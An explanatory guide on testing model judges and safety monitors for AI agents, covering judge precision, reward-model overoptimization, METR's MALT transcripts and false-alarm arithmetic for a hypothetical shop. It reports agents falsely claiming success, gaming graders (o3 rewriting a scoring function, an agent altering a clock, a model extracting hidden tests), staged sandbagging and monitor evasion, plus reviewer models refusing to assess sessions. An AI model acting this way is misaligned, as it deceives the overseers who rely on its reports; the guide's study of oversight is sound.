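A *rubric* splits the grade into items that the judge scores one by one, such as "the agent reproduced the double charge", "refunds still work" and "no tests are missing". A person can then see which item a grade depends on and correct just that item. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) applies this idea to every step of a session. The judge identifies which subgoal a step serves and decides whether that subgoal was achievable at the time and whether the step made progress. But if the shop only adds up the points, a fix that breaks refunds can still get a high total, so essential items should be conditions for passing.

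Models can also help design a judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an automated research agent's attempt to build one. The agent improved on the human expert's best design when it started from that design, but the paper concludes that discovering the main principles still took human expertise.

Some newer judges collect their own evidence. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) examines the machine after the agent has finished, and *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that inspect the agent's environment. The shop's judge could make a test purchase and count the charges. It would then rely less on the agent's own report, but it would need access to the system, which the shop would have to limit as it would for any other agent.

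### How well judges agree with experts

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 sessions in which agents used websites for tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and managing IT. Six experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. In a subset of sessions that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The researchers then compared the judgments of 12 models with those of the experts.

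None of the judges reached 70% precision, which Lù and colleagues define as the share of sessions a judge passed that had succeeded. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and passed 83.1% of the successful sessions.

A precision of 70% means that 30% of the sessions the judge passed were failures, not that it passed 30% of the failures. If 250 of 1,000 sessions succeeded, the judge would pass 208 of them and about 90 (12%) of the 750 failures. If 750 had succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 95%. The agents in the study date from early 2025 and failed most of their tasks, so the 70% figure probably understates how precise judges would be with today's agents, though a better agent's failures may be harder to detect.

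The five benchmarks' official rule-based checks had the opposite weakness. Of the sessions they passed, 83.8% had succeeded, but they passed only 55.9% of all successful sessions. For example, when a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, a full sentence naming Acadia National Park was rejected because the check accepted only the name.

Such errors also affect comparisons between agents. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the benchmarks:

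| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Experts rated GPT-4o clearly better than Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rule-based check both ranked Qwen higher. A company that used either method to choose between the two would have picked the worse agent. The judge was GPT-4o, so bias toward its own model can't explain the result.

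What the agent wrote often misled the judges. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this without seeing the page. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge graded the purchase as complete.

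The results on side effects are even more discouraging for oversight. Lù and colleagues tested a judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini with four combinations of inputs, and at most 7.2% of its side-effect warnings, or about one in 14, were correct.

More recent tests suggest that a confident agent can still mislead a judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the system shows they haven't. In two customer-service settings, agents made such claims in 45% to 48% of their failures. Five judge models, tested with five kinds of instructions, had trouble detecting them. Their best AUROC was 0.65, meaning the judge would rank a random false claim as more suspicious than a random other session 65% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. On a set of coding-agent sessions, the same judges reached only 0.54. Advani found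 that the judges relied on signs such as confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

Simple detectors that count words did far better, scoring 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks outside their training data. They were trained on labelled sessions from the same setting, so a company would need its own labels to build one. They would also make a poor training reward, because an agent could improve its score by changing its wording without doing better work.

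Judges also disagree about why an agent failed. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled 150 sessions, including whether the agent, the checker, or a broken task caused a recorded failure. They disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74 sessions, and people reviewed all 74. A company that counts failures to decide whether to replace its agent should therefore have people check some of the causes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle customers' transactions, also argues for correcting reported quality for the judge's measured miss rate.

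### OpenAI's code reviewer

At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request, including those that Codex writes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how it works. Earlier review models usually received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. This one can search the whole repository and run code, so it can check whether a change breaks something in another file. With this access, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

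OpenAI accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a developer at the shop takes 15 minutes to check a comment, and a wrong comment causes another 30 minutes of confusion. A comment that would save ten hours of work on a payment bug if correct is worth making even with only an 8% chance of being right. One that would save 30 minutes on a minor display bug needs more than a 75% chance. The shop should therefore ask for more comments on payment code than elsewhere. Users of OpenAI's reviewer can do this by writing guidelines for a whole repository or part of it.

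The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

These response rates are only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment, or follow a wrong one because Codex can make the change in seconds. The rates also don't measure recall. OpenAI says fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, which would be better evidence, but it doesn't give a figure.

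Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. When they reduced the reviewer's compute further, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The reviewer and the model that wrote the code are the same underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots. The test also can't reveal bugs that both people and the reviewer miss.

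OpenAI uses different checks to train its coding models than to review real code. A false alarm in training wastes nobody's time, so the training checks can be oversensitive. They can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code doesn't have. The researchers warn that a model trained too hard on one judge's scores may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

### When the score rises but quality falls

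In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for a judge's score. They used models that answer written questions, and the judge was a *reward model*, which is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model to supply the "true" scores and trained smaller ones on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then selected answers that scored well with a small reward model, or trained the answering model to produce them, and checked those answers with the large one.

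At first both scores rose. After a while the small model's score continued to rise, but the true score fell. This is *overoptimization*.

To describe the curves, the researchers needed a measure of how far the answers had moved from the model's original behaviour. They used the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as they shift. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R, relative to its starting value, follows these formulas:

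- For best-of-n selection, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

α describes how much the first steps of optimization improve true quality, and β describes how fast that gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the reward model, and a larger reward model or more data gives a higher peak. With best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

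For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the effect of taking more attempts. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.35. It also assumes the judge's score rises in proportion to d, a simpler relationship than Gao and colleagues found. Zero is the average quality of a single attempt.

| Attempts | KL divergence | Judge's score (here equal to d) | True quality |
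|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | −0.01 |

Quality is highest when the judge picks from about 20 attempts. When it picks from 10,000, its top choice is no better than an average first attempt. Someone who watches only the judge's score would see steady progress and keep adding attempts. To find the peak, people have to grade the attempts the judge picks. Attempts that the judge overrates are common among its picks but too rare overall for a random sample to reveal the problem.

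Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mostly from answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may also prefer answers that are far too long. They show that, under simple assumptions, random error in the judge's scores makes true quality rise more slowly than the score but never makes it fall. A common safeguard is to penalize the model being trained for moving away from its original behaviour. In their experiments, this helped no more than stopping the training earlier would have.

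The formula for best-of-n selection is well supported for this setup, because Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 attempts and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But neither study tested agents with tools, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop holding once models were capable enough to manipulate the judge deliberately.

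### How cheating corrupts a grade

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR (2026) tested it on software tasks in June. The tests were meant to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

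An automatic check that compares the answer with the expected one would give these attempts full marks. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how METR scores them:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
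| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

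The 11.3-hour figure also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, since undetected cheating counts as success. A company that grades its own agents has the same problem. If the shop's agent passes 90 of 100 tasks and a reviewer finds that 10 of those passes were fake, the success rate is at most 80%. To estimate the rate more precisely, the shop has to know how many fakes the reviewer misses.

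Training a model not to cheat can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping, because the penalty applies only to cheating that someone detects. METR welcomed that OpenAI doesn't train its models on what they write in their chain of thought, since this reduces the pressure to conceal intentions. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. For the same reason, a developer should keep at least one judge, and some human grading, entirely separate from training.

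### Correcting the judge as the agent changes

A developer can also update the judge during training. The training pauses, people grade some of the model's latest work, and the judge learns from their grades before training resumes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final true score is

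R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra rounds add βd log k to the true score. They reduce the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from random error. The researchers note that the formula must fail at some point, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

The alternative is to collect more human comparisons before training begins. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much this can help in a simplified model where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality can't exceed

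σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is much larger than log(pM), the model has moved further than the comparisons can guide it and is at risk of overoptimization. The benefit of extra comparisons also shrinks quickly. Even if every answer were relevant to every question (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37%.

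Their experiments agree with the general shape, although a curve based on log M fitted almost as well as one based on the square root of log M. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people. They also used the scores to select among finished answers, not to train a model. Their limit applies to comparisons chosen in advance, so feedback on a model's latest work could do better.

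*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested natural language feedback on two tasks with no right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI safety research. A copy of each model served as its routine judge. The expert was a much stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans) that wrote a detailed critique and gave a score.

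In the version that relied on prompts, training went as follows:

1. The model trains on the everyday judge's scores.
2. Every 50 steps, the expert grades about 100 outputs to check whether real quality is still rising.
3. If the expert's scores have fallen significantly, training stops and the expert grades fresh outputs.
4. The researchers use the expert's critiques to write a better prompt for the everyday judge, and training continues.

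In a second version, they periodically fine-tuned the everyday judge on the expert's critiques instead of changing its prompt. They compared both versions with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. In the table, 0% is the model's performance before training and 100% is its performance after direct training.

| How the everyday judge learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
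|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | 39% |
| Better prompts | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning worked well, but the critiques were essential. When the researchers trained the story judge on the expert's scores alone, overoptimization began within 200 steps in every round, even though the judge had as much data as in the most successful version. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This is convenient for human experts, who often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a piece of work than to score it out of 100.

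For the experiment plans, improving the judge's prompt did no better than leaving the judge uncorrected. For the stories, the first new rubric helped but later ones didn't. In the later rounds, the judge's scores were close to the maximum while the expert's had stopped improving. Gao and colleagues described the same pattern, but here it appeared with a judge that reasons in words and follows a rubric. The researchers used most of the expert grades in this version to detect overoptimization and choose between prompts. They needed these checks because they found overoptimization hard to undo.

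There was also no reliable early warning that the stories would get worse. Judges that agreed more closely with the expert before training usually gave better results, but in some later rounds the stories got worse even though the judge's scores still correlated with the expert's. Choosing the outputs on which the judge was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

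Even a tenfold reduction would leave too much work for most companies. Cutting 100,000 critiques to about 10,000 would still take one expert around 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, or most of a working year. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Since a Claude model acted as the expert, the study shows that a weak model can learn a stronger model's taste from fewer examples. Human experts may disagree with one another more, and their standards may be harder for a model to learn.

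## Testing a reviewer model and counting its false alarms

Auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test and 81% of the unsafe actions in AmPermBench. The online shop can't tell from either figure how often the gate would miss a bad action in its own repository, so it has to test the reviewer on cases like its own. It then has to work out how many false alarms its staff would have to read.

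### A test procedure

The same steps work for a gate, a monitor or a judge.

1. Write a definition of the bad behaviour, with examples just inside and just outside it. When METR (2025) tested session monitors, it told them that rewriting a test to make it easier to pass is cheating but adding a new test is not. The definition should also settle whether a failed attempt counts, and whether people will label single actions or whole sessions.

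2. Collect bad cases from real sessions, construct others, and add harmless cases that resemble them. If the set includes an agent deleting a colleague's branch, it should also include one deleting the user's own branch. The shop also needs a random sample of ordinary work to measure the false-positive rate.

3. Have people who know the systems label every case without seeing the reviewer's verdict. If they read "no problem found" first, they will probably look less carefully, and the reviewer's mistakes will end up in the answer key. Two people should label some of the cases independently to show how often people disagree.

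4. Set aside part of the cases before anyone adjusts the reviewer's instructions. Split them by task, since two sessions on the same task can be nearly identical. If somebody rewrites the instructions because of a mistake on a held-out case, that case is no longer held out.

5. Fix the alert threshold, then run the held-out cases with the same model, settings and instructions as in daily use. Count refusals, timeouts and unreadable replies separately.

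6. Report the results for each type of case. A reviewer that catches 86 of 90 leaked passwords but only 2 of 10 deletions of someone else's branch has 88% recall overall, which hides the fact that it misses most of the deletions.

7. Repeat the test whenever the agent, the reviewer or its instructions change. The old cases are enough after a change of reviewer. After a change of agent, the shop also needs sessions from the new one.

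Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used some of these steps to look for monitor evasion and overselling of success in 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent said it had converted the integration tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Zhang had Claude Fable draft a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which people then corrected. The researchers tried these on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the severe flags a sceptical second reading. Severe cases of each behaviour appeared in around 2% of sessions.

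Checking a sample of the reviewer's flags reveals false alarms but not missed cases. At a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions contain only about two severe cases of each kind, so the researchers had little chance of noticing cases their reviewer missed, and the true rates could be higher.

### What each kind of case can show

Real cases show how the reviewer handles mistakes that the shop's agent makes. But like Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, they include only what somebody noticed, so the reviewer's recall on them will probably be higher than its recall on all bad actions. They will also lack the rarest and most serious actions, such as deleting the orders table, which the shop's agent has probably never taken.

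Constructed cases can fill that gap, and whoever writes them knows the right answer, but they can look artificial. Anthropic measured this for sessions produced by Petri, a tool in which one model sets up situations to test another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared these sessions with real Claude Code sessions, it picked the artificial one as more realistic only 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart. Giving the tool real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the share to 32.8%. A reviewer might find an artificial session suspicious for reasons unrelated to the harm in it, so the shop should change one action in a real session rather than invent a whole one.

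The shop can also instruct an agent to misbehave during a real task. This produces complete sessions in which the harm is mixed with ordinary work, but an agent told to misbehave may do so more obviously than one that misbehaves unprompted.

To test how well a reviewer catches an agent that tries to avoid detection, evaluators need cases designed for that purpose. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors became substantially less reliable when the agent knew it was being monitored. The UK's AI Security Institute had one team train models to underperform deliberately and another team try to identify them. Reading the models' outputs didn't work, because the first team had trained them to imitate weaker models very closely. Prompts designed to make the models admit to underperforming also failed. Methods that examined the models'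 internal activity were more promising.

Some harm is also spread over several sessions. One agent might weaken the shop's login check, and another might copy customer data through the gap a week later, though each session looks harmless by itself. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one session at a time miss such failures. To test for them, the shop has to give the reviewer related sessions as a single case.

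### METR's labelled sessions

METR had been using monitors to look for cheating in its evaluations but had no labelled sessions to test them on. In October 2025, it introduced MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 sessions in which 21 models worked on software and research tasks. It published 7,179 of them and held back those on tasks that weren't already public. Most of the labelled misbehaviour is reward hacking or *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming).

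The reward-hacking cases are real. METR looked for abnormal scores, searched the records for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had models classify some sessions. People reviewed every case before including it, and confirmed 103 sessions in which an agent bypassed or ignored the constraints of its task. In one, the agent was supposed to make a training script run faster but handed in the original, untrained model.

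METR found no real examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. In 1,505 sessions, the model followed instructions to sabotage the task, refuse it, solve only part of it, imitate a weaker model, or reason about whether to underperform. Its chain of thought often mentioned these instructions, which would have revealed to a monitor which sessions involved sandbagging. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to remove such mentions, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The reasoning from all the other sessions went through the same process, so that a monitor couldn't identify the sandbagging sessions by traces of editing. METR checked a hundred edited sessions and found no mistakes.

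Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 sessions, of which 1,014 were benign. METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 are benign too, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which would be nearly 500 sessions, several times the number of confirmed reward hacks. If a monitor correctly flagged one of these, it would be counted as a false alarm, so METR reported results only for sessions that people had reviewed. The shop likewise should not assume that a session is harmless just because nobody complained about it.

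The monitors were general-purpose models with a short written prompt. METR split each session into chunks, repeated the first five messages with every chunk for context, and asked for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. Given one bad session and one benign one, the best monitors scored the bad one higher 96% of the time for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging.

METR then set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate, roughly what its staff had time to review. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking figure is based on only about 100 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%.

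Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to detecting reward hacking, because the cheating is visible in the code. But it made sandbagging harder to detect, because some signs appear only in the reasoning. The reward-hacking finding is tentative, since METR had few reward-hacking sessions with visible reasoning.

Some misses were blatant. One agent was supposed to speed up a program but instead changed the clock, so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the session a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers, which a person reading only that explanation would have believed.

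METR's test was also easier than ordinary use in that it compared sessions containing the behaviour in question with entirely benign ones. When METR added sessions with other kinds of misbehaviour, the monitors raised more false alarms, for example by flagging signs of sandbagging as reward hacking. METR doesn't consider a good result on MALT sufficient evidence that a monitor can detect real risks.

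### The same test a year later

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test in October 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They started from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models that read the records had cost roughly $400,000 in fees.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. METR's earlier figures were 87% and 78%, so almost all the improvement was in detecting reward hacking. Newer models may not be the reason, since OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, attributes a 98% catch rate to GPT-5, which METR had already tested. METR ran GPT-5 without its extended reasoning, which could account for some of the difference.

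Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system that solves programming contest problems. The model discovered that it shared a code library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. Its chain of thought said that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct, which made the hack easy to catch. The auditors missed some subtler reward hacking. OpenTools reports catch rates of 71% to 81% for sandbagging, but all the cases were synthetic, so these rates mainly describe sabotage that someone had requested.

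MALT consists of evaluation tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset focused on risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They also considered what happens at scale more closely than METR did. According to OpenTools, the auditors would produce 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the harder they try to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they have to sift through. They don't think the models they tested are feasible for uses where catching nearly every case is essential. But they find the models extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. For that estimate, a company can correct the total for known error rates without identifying which flags are wrong.

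Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the sessions. Hall and Thompson had kept METR's prompt to make the results comparable, and they suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals. They don't explain why the models refused, but the sessions may have resembled harmful requests, since some MALT agents search for passwords or plan sabotage. If so, a reviewer may refuse most often on the sessions that most need review.

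If a reviewer model refuses to judge a session, the refusal shouldn't count as a clean verdict. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 bad sessions, refuses ten, and catches 81 of the other 90. Its recall is 81%, but leaving out the refusals would raise the figure to 90%. The operator should send refused sessions to another model or a person. If the software automatically switches to a weaker model, the operator needs to test that model too.

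### Why most flags can be wrong

Both studies fixed the false-positive rate at 5%, but precision also depends on the base rate. Take N cases with a base rate b, and a reviewer with recall r and false-positive rate f. There are Nb bad cases, and the reviewer flags Nbr of them. There are N(1 − b) good cases, and it wrongly flags N(1 − b)f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

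Suppose the shop's agents take a million actions in a month and 100 of them are dangerous. The gate has 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate, as in Anthropic's test of auto mode.

- It catches 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and misses 17.
- It wrongly flags 0.4% of the other 999,900 actions, which is about 4,000.
- Its precision is 83 out of 4,083, or about 2%.

The gate judges 99.6% of the harmless actions correctly, but 98% of its flags are wrong. Catching all 100 dangerous actions would raise precision only from 2% to 2.4%, while halving the false-positive rate would roughly double it. At the gate's current recall and false-positive rate, about 1 action in 200 would have to be dangerous for half the flags to be correct.

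Hall and Thompson's ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches won't apply everywhere, because it depends on the share of sessions that are bad. By the same formula, an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of sessions were bad. If only 0.1% were bad, the same auditor would raise about 51 false alarms for each catch.

The base rate can change sharply with the agent's model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 78% for Grok and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. A monitor with 87% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 98% on Grok and 68% on Claude Opus 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of cases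 in tests by the startup Gray Swan. At that rate, the same monitor's precision would be 12%. A company that switches to a better-behaved agent should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong, even if the monitor's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

### Reviewer hours

If a person needs five minutes per flag, reviewing the 4,083 flags takes 340 hours, about a month's work for two full-time employees. That is about four hours for each dangerous action caught. Carlucci and colleagues report roughly thirty summaries a week for Anthropic's internal monitoring. At that rate, reviewing the flags from one month would take more than two and a half years.

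The 340 hours apply only if a person reads every flag. Auto mode mostly avoids this by sending blocked actions back to the agent. A person who did read every flag would see one real danger for every 48 false alarms and might start dismissing flags by reflex. If staff recognize 90% of the dangerous actions among the flags, they stop 75 of the original 100. If they do only as well as the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, who caught 13.6%, they stop 11. The shop should also plant cases among the flags to test the people who read them.

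### Adding a second check

Another model could read the flags before a person does. In the next table, this model passes 90% of the dangerous actions on to the person, but the number of false alarms it removes varies. All these rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions reaching staff | False alarms reaching staff | Precision | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 340 |
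| Second check removes half the false alarms | 75 | 2,000 | 4% | 173 |
| Second check removes 95% of them | 75 | 200 | 27% | 23 |

The second check saves up to 317 hours but misses eight dangerous actions. It saves less if the second reviewer flags the same harmless actions as the first, which a similar model with the same information would probably do quite often. The shop should therefore test the second reviewer on actions the first one flagged, because its false-positive rate on ordinary actions is likely to be much lower than on those.

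A second check can raise recall if it lets the first stage be more lenient and flag more cases. In experiments by Kale and colleagues, sending only the flagged cases to people for a second check improved recall by about 15% at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Changing the threshold

If the reviewer gives scores, the shop can also raise the score at which it flags an action. This reduces the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this trade-off for companies that can afford to have people check perhaps one action in 10,000. A weaker model scored every action in about 2,000 benign sessions, which averaged 41 actions each, and in sessions where the agent was acting maliciously. At low false-positive rates, the results tended to follow a straight line:

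logit(recall) = a + s × logit(false-positive rate), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The constants a and s depend on the reviewer. Redwood Research counted a malicious session as caught if any action in it scored above the threshold, but the table below applies the same formula to single actions. The table starts from the shop's gate and uses an invented slope, s = 0.5.

| False-positive rate | Caught out of 100 | False alarms | Precision | Hours |
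|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 94 | 40,000 | 0.2% | 3,340 |
| 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 340 |
| 0.04% | 61 | 400 | 13% | 38 |
| 0.004% | 33 | 40 | 45% | 6 |

The setting in the last row has the best precision, but it lets through two thirds of the dangerous actions. It makes more sense to compare how many hours of work each additional catch takes. Going from 0.04% to 0.4% catches 22 more dangerous actions for about 300 hours of work, or 14 hours each. That is worthwhile if one of those actions would have deleted the orders table. Going from 0.4% to 4% takes about 270 hours per additional catch, so the shop would do better to remove the agent's access to the most valuable data.

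Not every reviewer can be adjusted this finely. Most of METR's monitors gave few scores other than 0 and 10, so moving the threshold between them would have changed little. The shop should check how its reviewer's scores are distributed before it plans to use a stricter threshold.

The test also needs enough harmless cases to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a reviewer raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless sessions, that limit is 0.3%. To confirm a rate below 0.004%, the shop would need 75,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. When dangerous actions are very rare, people don't have to label all of these, because the shop can run the reviewer on ordinary traffic and have people examine only the flags. Measuring misses takes far more human work, because people have to look for them among the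 actions the reviewer didn't flag.

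## How many human judgments are still needed

If a model labels every session, the number of sessions that people must still judge depends on how their judgments will be used. To show that the model can replace one of its human reviewers, a company needs at least three people to judge the same 50 to 100 cases. To estimate how often its agents do harm, it needs people to check a few hundred random sessions, and to repeat the check as the work changes. If the model decides only the cases where its confidence is above a cutoff, the company needs several hundred human labels to set that cutoff, and people must decide the remaining cases.

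### Comparing the model with a group of reviewers

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model can replace an annotator, a person who labels cases. The model must agree with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla at the online shop and the model each label the same 100 sessions as harmful or harmless.

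1. Leave Ana out. For each session, calculate what share of the other annotators agree with the model and what share agree with Ana.
2. Count the sessions in which the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and those in which Ana's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. Dividing by 100 gives two rates, ρ(model) and ρ(Ana).
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(model) > ρ(Ana) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
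4. Repeat this with Ben and Carla, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, summaries and pictures of skin lesions. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Within the skin lesion dataset, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with questions about shape. This variation within a single dataset is another reason to test commands, plans and finished code separately.

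No model passed on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The comparison was coarse, with only about two expert labels per item, but it shows that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a pass.

The test works poorly if each person labels only a few cases. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used it with 288 annotators who rated ten pairs each, which left too little data per person for a meaningful result. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing panels instead of individuals. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel drops. About 100 cases are often enough. The annotators don't all have to label the same cases, so the method would suit a company whose staff each review different sessions.

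Neither test can show that the annotators are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a model that always copies the majority gets the best possible score. Suppose the agent deletes a colleague's branch in ten of the 100 sessions, and Ana, Ben and Carla label all ten harmless because they can't see who owns the branch. A model that checks the owner, flags those ten sessions and agrees with the annotators on the rest fails the test at ε = 0.1, while a model that repeats their mistake passes.

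When harm is rare, a model that never flags anything can also pass the test. If only five of the 100 sessions are harmful and all three annotators recognize them, the model still matches everyone on the other 95. It scores only 0.05 below each annotator, a small enough gap to pass at ε = 0.1. The shop should use a set in which about half the cases are harmful, or the version of the test that Calderon and colleagues designed for unbalanced labels.

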